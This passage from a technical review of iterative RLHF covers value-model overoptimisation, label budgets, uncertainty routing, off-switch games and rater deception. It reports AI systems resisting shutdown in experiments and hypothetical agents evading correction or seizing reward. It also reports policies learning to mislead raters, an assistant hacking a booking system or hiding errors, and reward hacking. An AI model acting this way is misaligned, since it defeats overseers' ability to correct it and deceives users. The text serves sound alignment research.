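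Pooling gave the highest true reward, most clearly at KL divergences of 50 to 200. Beyond about 200, the first round's policy scored below zero, while every fourth-round policy stayed above zero. The ranking was already visible in the second round.

Pooling did best mainly because it used more comparisons. The sampled version had the same mixture of old and new comparisons as the full pool but only a quarter as many, and it did only slightly better than the latest set alone. This fits the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that value models learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With 50,000 new comparisons a round, keeping old ones might help much less.

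Old labels also remain true. If a rater preferred a clear answer to a rambling one in round one, that is still a good reason to score rambling answers low in round four, even if the policy no longer rambles. A value model trained only on recent outputs could unlearn this preference. Keeping the old labels is especially important if the policy restarts each round, because it will produce the early kinds of output again.

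Unlike a simulated rater's preferences, people's can change. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes work in which standard direct preference optimisation deteriorated as preferences drifted, while giving older comparisons exponentially less weight kept the losses bounded. But this weighting reduces the effective amount of data. If each round's labels count half as much as the next round's, four rounds supply the equivalent of fewer than two, so a developer who expects little drift does better to weight all rounds equally.

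Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the value models from successive rounds. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' weights to make a single model. With 70-million-parameter value models, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest model. With 160-million-parameter models, by the fourth round, averaging the scores and taking the lowest each did nearly as well as pooling the data. These two methods need less refitting, but training the policy then requires running every old value model.

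A developer can also keep most of the value model fixed and learn only a correction to it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a reward function written by a person and add a learned correction, which they refit each round on all the comparisons so far. When the original function ranks a pair wrongly, the correction can either raise the score of the preferred behaviour or lower the score of the other. Their method favours lowering, because reward hacking usually exploits behaviour that scores too high. It relaxes this preference over successive rounds in case the error is instead a score that is too low.

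None of these methods guarantees that the loop will reach a stable value model. Wolf and colleagues call a value model stable if it would stay the same after the developer optimised a policy against it, collected new labels and refitted it. Theorems show that repeated refitting converges to such a model if, among other conditions, small changes in the value model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. Optimisation magnifies small differences in score, so this condition generally fails.

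Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that refitting the value model can make its errors worse. The policy determines which outputs the value model learns about, but standard training ignores this influence. In their small simulations, the policy at first approached the best behaviour and then drifted away from it, even though the value model was continually refitted with accurate labels. This was most likely when the value model was too simple to represent the true reward. Correcting it for some outputs then introduced errors for others, and the policy moved towards those new errors.

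Their remedy moves each output's score further in the direction of the last update. In its simplest form, it adds $\gamma(r_t - r_{t-1})$ to the current value model's score $r_t$, where $r_{t-1}$ is the previous version's score and $\gamma$ is a chosen strength. Suppose a refit lowered an answer's score from 3 to 2. That suggests the answer was overrated and may still be, so with $\gamma$ at 0.5 the policy trains on a score of 1.5.

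They tested a version for comparisons on a 1-billion-parameter language model and 817 questions. A separate judge preferred the corrected policy's answer on 242 questions and the standard policy's on 201, with 374 ties. A version with access to the simulated rater's true preferences won by 440 to 256, so the estimate from successive updates captures only part of the available benefit. The test trained only the final layer of the value model, and the problem is worst for simple models like this.

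### Continuing or starting again

Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for the policy in each new round: the original model, the latest policy, and an average of the latest policy's weights with the weights it had started from. Starting from the original model was the most reliable. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Averaging the weights produced steady improvement but did not match the results of starting from the original model, and it failed in the runs with the worst overoptimisation.

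Ye and Benton had their policies continue from the last checkpoint and still closed the whole gap. They aimed to pause at the point of overoptimisation, while Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round. Ye and Benton's value models were also far larger. These differences probably explain why the two results seem to conflict. Like Wolf and colleagues, Ye and Benton found overoptimisation hard to reverse, and their lighter story runs became unstable in later rounds. With Haiku 4.5, overoptimisation came on more suddenly, and further updates often did little to bring the value model back into agreement with the expert. Both studies suggest that a policy can continue if it pauses early, but that new labels often come too late for one that has gone well past its peak.

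One reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the policy still produces. Suppose a good kind of answer originally appears one time in ten. With eight samples per prompt, at least one will be of that kind 57% of the time. If overoptimisation reduces its frequency to one in 10,000, the chance falls to 0.08%, and even a perfect value model will rarely have such an answer to reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a basic form of reinforcement learning can narrow a policy in this way and then take exponentially longer to improve it, even when the starting model gave good answers reasonable probability and a penalty discouraged the policy from moving away from that model.

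Starting again restores that variety but repeats some of the training. If each round adds 500 steps, a policy that continues for three rounds takes 1,500 steps. One that restarts each round takes 500, then 1,000, then 1,500, or 3,000 in all. Restarting needs no additional labels, because the value model already stores what the expert taught. Ye and Benton confirmed this for stories. New policies trained from scratch closed the whole gap when they used the value model from round two or three, but not when they used the one from round one, which had learned only from the starting policy's outputs.

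A value model that works for the policy trained beside it does not always work for a new one. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot to run, keeping the number of comparisons fixed and varying how much it practiced between them. More practice improved the robot's own policy, but new policies trained on the resulting value model did worse. The comparisons had come mostly from good running, so the value model gave little useful feedback to a policy that could not yet run. The effect did not appear in their simpler grid worlds. Where it does occur, it is another reason to keep the earliest labels when restarting.

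Developers who save checkpoints during training can return to one instead of starting over, which takes less compute. *Long-MDR* (2026), on agents that do long research tasks, treats a policy as collapsed when its outputs keep getting less varied and its reward has stopped rising. The developers then restore an earlier checkpoint and resume training with a lower learning rate and a stronger bonus for variety.

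A model can recover without going back to an earlier version if the developer can identify the fault exactly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model had learned to cheat on number puzzles before reinforcement learning began. Subtracting a fixed penalty whenever a program detected cheating let the true reward recover and keep rising. No such test exists for a story whose prose has gradually become overwritten, so a developer would have to rely on the expert to notice.

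### A label budget

Ye and Benton's fine-tuning settings show what resources the loop requires. The totals below assume three rounds (one initial batch and two updates).

| Task and setting | Initial labels | Labels per update | Steps per round | Total labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 40,000 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 18,000 | about 80% |
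| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 6,000 | about 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 12,000 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 6,000 | 100% |

Each training step for stories uses 64 outputs, eight for each of eight prompts, so an expert who graded every story in a 2,000-step run would supply 128,000 labels. The ultra-light setting uses about a twentieth of that number and the heavy setting about a third, in line with the savings Ye and Benton report.

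For stories, tripling the budget from 6,000 to 18,000 labels made no clear difference. The ultra-light setting made up for its smaller batches by training on each critique nine times instead of three. Closing the last fifth of the gap took another 22,000 labels, though the heavy setting also had longer rounds. Ye and Benton think better-tuned training might have prevented the instability that limited the lighter settings.

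The first batch has to be large. Fine-tuning on a small number of critiques initially made the value model agree less with the expert than it had before any training, and reversing that drop took between 1,000 and 10,000 labels. A developer who can collect only a few hundred is limited to the prompt-based methods.

Those methods need few examples for the prompt itself, but the developer still has to check whether the new prompt works and whether the policy has started to overoptimise. Ye and Benton found that reliably measuring the agreement between the value model and the expert takes on the order of 1,000 labels. A fiftieth of 128,000 is 2,560, so two checks of 1,000 labels each would use 78% of the expert's budget and leave 560 for the rubrics and examples that teach the value model.

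Developers can use the same labels to measure the value model's drift and to fine-tune it. When a new batch of 1,500 labels arrives, they can first compare the expert's scores with the old value model's, then train on the critiques. The comparison shows how far the value model had drifted by the end of the round, but not when the drift began.

The form of the feedback may affect how much time human experts need as much as the number of labels does. If reading a story and writing a detailed critique takes 15 minutes, the ultra-light budget of 6,000 labels takes 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person. If giving only a score takes five minutes, the same budget takes 500 hours. Checks need only scores, so two checks of 1,000 stories each would take about 167 hours, and the developer can request critiques only for the outputs that will train the value model.

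## How the system should act while its value model is uncertain

The policy keeps training on outputs that no rater has judged between batches of labels, and a finished system may have to act on scores that could be wrong. A developer can discount doubtful scores, send doubtful cases to a better judge, or design the system to wait for a person's decision.

### Discounting doubtful scores

Discounting needs no new judgements. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining an ensemble's scores into one reward for training. One averages the scores and another takes the lowest. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement, so that the policy trains on

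$$\bar{r} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_K),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the $K$ members' scores and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose four members of an ensemble score a plain answer 5, 5, 4 and 4, and an odd one 9, 9, 8 and 2. The odd answer has the higher average, 7 to 4.5, but the plain one has the higher minimum, 4 to 2. The plain answer also comes out ahead, by about 4.4 to 2.8, if we penalise disagreement by subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance from the average, with $\lambda$ at 0.5.

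If the reward is the average score across an ensemble, one badly wrong member can raise the reward for a bad answer. If the reward is the lowest score, a bad answer gets a high reward only when every member overrates it. Both cautious rules reduced overoptimisation in the paper's experiments, but in the runs by Wolf and colleagues, averaging did about as well as taking the lowest score.

The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. Suppose each of five members overrates one output in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five overrate the same output only one time in 100,000, so the policy has difficulty finding such an output. If they all make the same mistakes, this happens one time in ten, and the lowest score is no safer than any single member's. Policies exploited such shared errors in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. The variance penalty may even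 steer a policy towards these errors, because it lowers the scores of outputs that only some members overrate but not the scores of outputs that all of them overrate.

Caution also has drawbacks. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that an ensemble takes extra memory and computation even when its members differ only in small adapters. The uncertainty penalty also lowers the scores of good but unfamiliar answers, so a strong penalty keeps the policy close to what raters have already seen. This hinders active learning because the policy produces fewer of the outputs whose labels would most improve the value model. A developer could train a second policy without the penalty and use it only to generate queries, but this would require another training run.

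### Asking a stronger judge

A cautious rule lowers the score of an answer the value model is uncertain about, without checking whether the answer is good. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, paired a fast value model with a slow, expensive judge that could check. They built the value model on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it on 6,766 human comparisons. It takes two answers together and predicts the difference in their scores. The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict.

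For each pair of answers, the value model also computes an uncertainty $u$, which is close to 1 for familiar pairs and rises for pairs unlike those in the training data. The method resembles the Bayesian linear head described earlier and needs only one model. If $u$ is at or below a threshold, training uses the value model's predicted score difference. If $u$ is above it, the judge compares the answers, and training uses a large score difference in the winner's favour, or zero for a tie. Because $u$ measures uncertainty that more data could reduce, the value model still scores a pair on which people split evenly if the training data covered similar pairs well.

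As a control, Xu and colleagues sent the judge the same number of pairs, chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each arrangement ranked correctly on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Share sent to judge | Value model alone | Random routing | Routing by uncertainty | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.3 | 87.5 | 89.2 | 92.3 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
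| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 68.0 | 70.0 | 71.6 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |

When 42.5% of RewardBench's pairs went to the judge, routing by uncertainty recovered 86% of the gap between the value model and the judge, compared with 36% for random routing. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of answers to mislead value models, routing by uncertainty recovered 69% and random routing 45% when 44.1% of pairs went to the judge. The judge took longer over the uncertain pairs, but routing by uncertainty was still more accurate for the same time. On RewardBench, sending 24% of pairs by uncertainty took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending 42.5% at random took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

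The gains were smaller when the researchers used the combined system to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the value model alone. It rose to 29.8% when the judge decided the 18% of pairs above the uncertainty threshold, and to 28.5% when the judge decided a similar share chosen at random. But sending the judge a random 6% of pairs gave 26.5%, worse than not using the judge at all. A few better judgements should not harm a policy, so chance probably shifts these results by a point or two, about as much as the 1.7-point gain from sending the judge the uncertain pairs.

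Xu and colleagues used each verdict only to update the policy. They note that adding the verdicts to the value model's training data would complete an active learning loop, and that the uncertain pairs could go to people instead. In either case, the value model's confident mistakes never reach the judge. The judge must also be more accurate than the value model on the pairs it receives. On RM-Bench's hardest comparisons, the judge, DeepSeek-R1, was right 79% of the time and the value model 45%. The developer has no such judge for a question that nobody judges reliably.

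### Waiting for permission

A system that acts in the world can also leave the decision to a person. But a capable system might instead disable its off switch and carry on, since it cannot finish most tasks once switched off. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for conditions that would give it a reason to wait for the person's decision.

Acting under uncertainty about a person's values can be modelled as an *assistance game*, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A person and a machine share the goal of maximising the person's utility, but only the person knows what that utility is, so the machine treats the person's behaviour as evidence about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very simple case, in which a robot is considering an action but does not know its utility to the person, $U$. The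 robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 6 − 8 = −2 on average. If the system waits for a perfect judge, who allows the action only when it is worth +10, the average is 6. A judge who errs 20% of the time blocks a fifth of the good actions and allows a fifth of the bad ones, so the average is 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2.

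| Chance of +10 | Act | Stop | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

Once the chance of +10 passes about 89%, the robot does better by acting than by deferring to the judge who errs 20% of the time. For a judge who errs 5% of the time, the threshold is about 97%. Higher stakes favour deferring. If the bad outcome were −200 and the chance of +10 were 95%, acting would yield −0.5 on average, while deferring to the judge who errs 20% of the time would yield 5.6.

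Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. When the person can err and the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

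where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of utility $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow $U$. The second is the expected loss if the person's interventions had nothing to do with $U$. In one of their examples, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

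*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But adding uncertainty has a drawback, because a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants has a stronger reason to wait but is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

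The advantage of asking before acting can be very small. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It considers every utility from −10 to 90 equally likely, so booking yields 40 on average and asking first yields 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear Alice's answer. If the chance of mishearing is more than about 1.2%, booking without asking is the better choice.

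Neth also doubts that every system would value the information. The usual proof assumes that the system maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability, but exact updating is intractable for many large problems. A system designed to guard against worst cases may also turn down information because the information could be misleading.

### Confidence in the wrong goal

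In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, turns this possibility into an objection to the whole approach.

Suppose a system has three candidate goals, and people try to switch it off while it is pursuing one of them. It concludes that one of the other two must be right, but does not know which. A compromise between them would achieve 50 out of 100, while people left to themselves would achieve 60. If these are the only options, the system should let people switch it off. But it could also avoid shutdown, observe people until it knows which goal is right, and then achieve 100. If it expects to learn this later, it has a reason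 to resist shutdown now.

This matters most if none of the system's candidate value models matches what people want. The system then settles on the best of the wrong candidates, and people have no way to correct it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an imaginary AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to ask people about colours, but once they have answered, it has no reason to let them stop it.

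The article also includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre behind assistance games. Russell replied that such an AI could exist only if its designers gave zero probability to every goal other than paperclips. He argued that if they had ruled out the true goal but kept one 0.1% away from it, people would still get at least 99.9% of the available utility. He also argued that continuing to observe is an action, and that the system should ask permission to do so unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

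Yudkowsky answered that a system stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He expects every learning rule anyone can currently state to settle on something far from human values. According to the article, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

Refusals can still correct a robot that gives the bad outcome a very small probability, but not one that gives it zero. In the example of the +10 action, suppose the robot puts the chance of the good outcome at 9,999 in 10,000 and knows that the judge errs 20% of the time. Each refusal is four times as likely if the action is bad, so it divides the odds that the action is good by four. After seven independent refusals, stopping is better than acting. A robot that began with zero probability on the bad outcome would attribute every refusal to the judge's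 mistakes, however many there were.

Russell's 99.9% figure refers to the utility people would receive after optimisation. A value model that is right about 99.9% of ordinary cases does not guarantee that much utility, because optimisation favours the outputs the model overrates.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake could make a system impossible to correct. In its example, a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. One time in ten, a sign error makes the system value the bad case at +54 instead of −50. It then takes the risky option whatever the person says, since 2 and 54 both exceed 1. Averaged across systems with and without the error, the result is negative however well the person gives instructions. A shutdown button does not help, because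 the faulty system still expects to gain by continuing.

Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown button raises the best average result to 0.9, unless the system can avoid the situation in which the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes the system shut down even when nothing is wrong. If the reward equals what the system would have earned by continuing, the system will avoid the button for even a trivial benefit.

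Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the system follows instructions and checks whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it keeps deferring. Carey gives the counterexample of a system that cannot tell two actions apart. It appears to predict every instruction perfectly, then carries out the worse action each time. Carey therefore favours a separate shutdown module, small enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The system would also need an incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks this is feasible but does not provide a design.

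Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, and a system that takes it seriously may prefer to stop because a catastrophe would be so bad. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts that a system will resist shutdown must assume it is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, and needs to defend that assumption. Carey's sign error could cause such confusion, but it does not show how often real training would do so.

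Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues told 13 language models, partway through a set of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. These experiments don't test the off-switch theorem, because nobody built these models to maintain explicit probabilities over human goals.

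### Feedback that keeps changing the reward

David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed another form of continual correction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable signals such as profit, exam results or heart rate. A neural network would combine these signals to suit the user's goal, so if the user asked to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would keep adjusting the network to correct misalignment. In a DeepMind podcast, Silver suggested that a system making too many paperclips would change course when it detected people's distress, but he said making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

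When an agent misbehaves today, its programmers switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that this works only until the agent becomes good enough at planning. A capable planner would anticipate the correction, treat it as an obstacle and plan around it. These agents judge a plan by a learned estimate of future reward, and the actual reward corrects that estimate only after they have carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer.

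The agent can also manipulate the feedback. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent can increase it by pressuring or deceiving the user. If the reward includes the user's step count, the agent can attach the step tracker to a paint shaker. Changing how these signals are combined does not help if every available combination rewards something harmful.

One commenter on the post replied that reward hacking also makes agents less useful, so developers may have to solve it before agents become capable enough to be dangerous. Byrnes answered that users can withhold the reward until they are sure of the result, for example until the money is in their bank account. Withholding the reward could make an agent profitable without making it trustworthy, and it would fail once the agent could seize control of the reward. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the incentive for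 long-range schemes, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

The objection applies to agents that plan far ahead, keep learning while in use, and get nearly all their motivation from reinforcement learning. Byrnes exempts the language models of 2025, whose behaviour came mostly from imitating human text, but notes that bad behaviour was increasing as reinforcement learning shaped more of what they did. A policy that only writes stories for raters has fewer ways to interfere with attempts to correct it than an agent with access to accounts and servers.

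The objection applies less directly to assistance games. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, feedback changes the reward, so an agent pursuing its current reward has a reason to prevent the change. In an assistance game, the goal stays fixed and feedback is evidence about it, so an agent that blocks feedback loses information. This gives the agent a reason to accept correction, but only while it expects to learn something from people that it couldn't learn as well after disabling its off switch.

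## What goes wrong when people answer questions they cannot judge

Asking people and deferring to their answers works only if the answers are usually right. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give three reasons why they may not be: the rater may see only part of what happened, lack the competence to assess it, or lack full access to their own values. Raters also run out of time. More labels help with only some of these problems.

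Suppose a rater has three minutes to check an answer about a story that takes twenty minutes to read. Collecting more labels can compensate for the lack of time if raters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of 25 raters is right about 85% of the time. But if the answer is misleading enough that each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and adding raters makes it even less likely to be right.

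Lang and Forré give an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture as an example of something people may lack the expertise to judge. A better mathematician may be able to check it, but if nobody can follow the proof, a thousand votes measure only how convincing it looks. A proof-checking program can sometimes determine whether the proof is correct, but no such program exists for a new kind of economic policy.

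*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), a talk by a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example in which the user cannot see the facts that matter. A user asks an assistant to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on somebody else's reservation, and the user, who sees only the confirmation, gives it a thumbs up. Even a thousand more users would probably approve if they saw only the confirmation, but someone who read the system's log might not.

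Dragan also describes a person who wants to overcome an addiction but in the moment approves of a response that feeds it. This person may know every relevant fact. More labels would record both wishes but wouldn't show which one the value model should learn.

### How informative questions can mislead

Active learning assumes that raters' answers are right on average. Suppose a learner is trying to work out whether people want outputs that are good or outputs that look good to the rater. The two hypotheses predict the same choice on most pairs of outputs, because a clear, correct answer is better than a garbled one and also looks better. The rater's choice on those pairs doesn't help the learner tell which hypothesis is true. A rule that maximises information gain therefore picks pairs on which the predictions differ, such as a true answer that sounds hesitant and a false one that sounds sure.

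The learner starts with even odds on whether the right standard for answers is "good" or "looks good", and assumes that the rater picks the better answer by that standard 90% of the time. On pairs where the two standards favour different answers, the rater actually picks the better-looking one 90% of the time. Each such pick is nine times as probable under "looks good" as under "good", so it multiplies the odds of "looks good" by nine. Three in a row move the odds to 729 to 1 in favour of "looks good", the wrong standard.

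If the hypotheses differ on 5% of pairs, a learner that asks at random needs about 60 questions to come across three contested pairs. An active learner needs only three questions, so it reaches the wrong conclusion 20 times as fast. At odds of 729 to 1, it has only about 0.015 bits of uncertainty left, so it would gain little by asking about such pairs again.

An ordinary check of the rater's accuracy might not reveal the problem. If 5% of pairs are contested, and the rater is right on 10% of those and 90% of the rest, their overall accuracy is 86%. A developer who expected 90% might not be alarmed, but the active learner relies almost entirely on the contested pairs, where the rater is usually wrong.

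A correct model of the rater's errors would prevent the mistake. If the learner models the rater as following appearance on these pairs whatever people value, both hypotheses predict the same answers, and the odds stay even. The answers still don't show which hypothesis is true, but the learner stops treating them as evidence. Allowing for the possibility of such errors also helps. If the learner assigns a 10% chance that a rater who values good answers would follow appearance on all such pairs, the odds in favour of "looks good" can never exceed 10 to 1, however many answers it collects.

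*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tested training a policy with labels for how strict each evaluator was, then giving it the labels for a strict evaluator at test time. This cut its average rate of wrongly agreeing from 47.9% to 21.6%, while shuffled labels made no difference. In three of the nine runs, the policy was no less prone to agree than the starting model. The method also requires knowing which evaluators are stricter.

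Another safeguard is to let raters answer "I cannot tell". If they do so on every contested pair, the odds stay even. But this works only for raters who notice that they can't judge, and raters who miss an error have no reason to say that they cannot tell. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, experts checked AI outputs, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

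Independent evidence can also correct the learner, if errors in that evidence do not depend on how an output looks. A developer might run a program on new inputs, read the booking system's log, or give an expert unlimited time. One check that is 99.9% reliable multiplies the odds in favour of "good" by 999, which outweighs the three misleading answers. But the learner has to assign the check this higher reliability. If it treats the check as another answer from a rater who is right 90% of the time, the check cancels only one of the three.

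### Models that learn to convince

Some evidence for this problem comes from the labels themselves. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis of Anthropic's comparison data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising a policy against value models sometimes favoured agreement over truth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

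*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model makes people worse at judging its output. The 7-billion-parameter policies answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. For the questions, the value model was trained either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on general comparisons by chatbot users. Policies that wrote programs were rewarded when the programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

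The researchers then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often these raters were wrong overall, and how often they accepted a wrong output, before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
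| Questions, general comparisons | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' actual correctness barely changed. In the first setup, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort after the policies were trained, still using the full three minutes on questions and spending slightly longer on programs. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and misled raters far less often.

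The study cannot show how many raters would have admitted they could not tell. A student judging a program earned \$9 for a fully confident correct verdict, \$1 for a wrong one and \$2 for saying "unsure". Someone with no idea would earn \$5 on average by guessing with full confidence. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they set the payments to discourage unsure answers.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later attempt by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll to reproduce the question-answering result with general comparisons, casts doubt on its cause. It found that the original code cut the passages so short that the policy lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The value model was not given the passages, so it could reward correct answers only by how the argument sounded. When the original setup was rerun, the policy gave the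 same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but withheld text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it still did not fall as the value model's score rose.

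Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say that cutting long inputs is common outside the largest laboratories, and that they withheld the passage from the value model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Their paper mentioned neither restriction.

The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, where the value model usually has the information it needs to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is more relevant to questions that nobody involved in the training can judge. In the original experiment, the policy usually could not produce the right answer except by chance and the value model could not identify it, so training could only make the policy more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or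 retrain policies in the other two setups. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

An explanation can also lead people to accept wrong answers, even when the model has not been trained further. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI answers, half of which were wrong. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was very high when people saw an explanation in the answer's favour, and lowest when they saw arguments both for and against it.

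### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a careful expert can approve the wrong thing if evidence is missing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log a rater reads. If the log is empty, the rater cannot tell whether the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or it never tried to install the software.

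Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6 and no attempt 0. If the installation succeeds half the time, an assistant that reports errors scores 0.5 on average, and one that hides them scores 0. But a rater who sees an empty log cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or made no attempt. A rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% values the empty log at −0.6, so hiding errors appears to score (6 − 0.6)/2 = 2.7 on average. Training then favours hiding errors unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

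If people are too suspicious, the assistant may instead fill the log with detail that nobody wants, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

They prove that these two problems cover every case in which what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and the policy that looks best to the rater is not the best one. Compared with the best policy, the one that looks best must either make the rater overestimate it more, or give up true reward so that the rater underestimates it less. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so more labels from the same viewpoint would not help.

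A learner could infer what raters want more accurately if it knew what they believed. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré describe, raters watched a simulated robot hand and thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Standard training would reward the hand for being in front of the ball. A learner that knew about this belief would conclude that the raters wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

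Lang and Forré write the true reward and the rater's score as

$$\text{true reward} = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega, \qquad \text{rater's score} = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega R_\omega,$$

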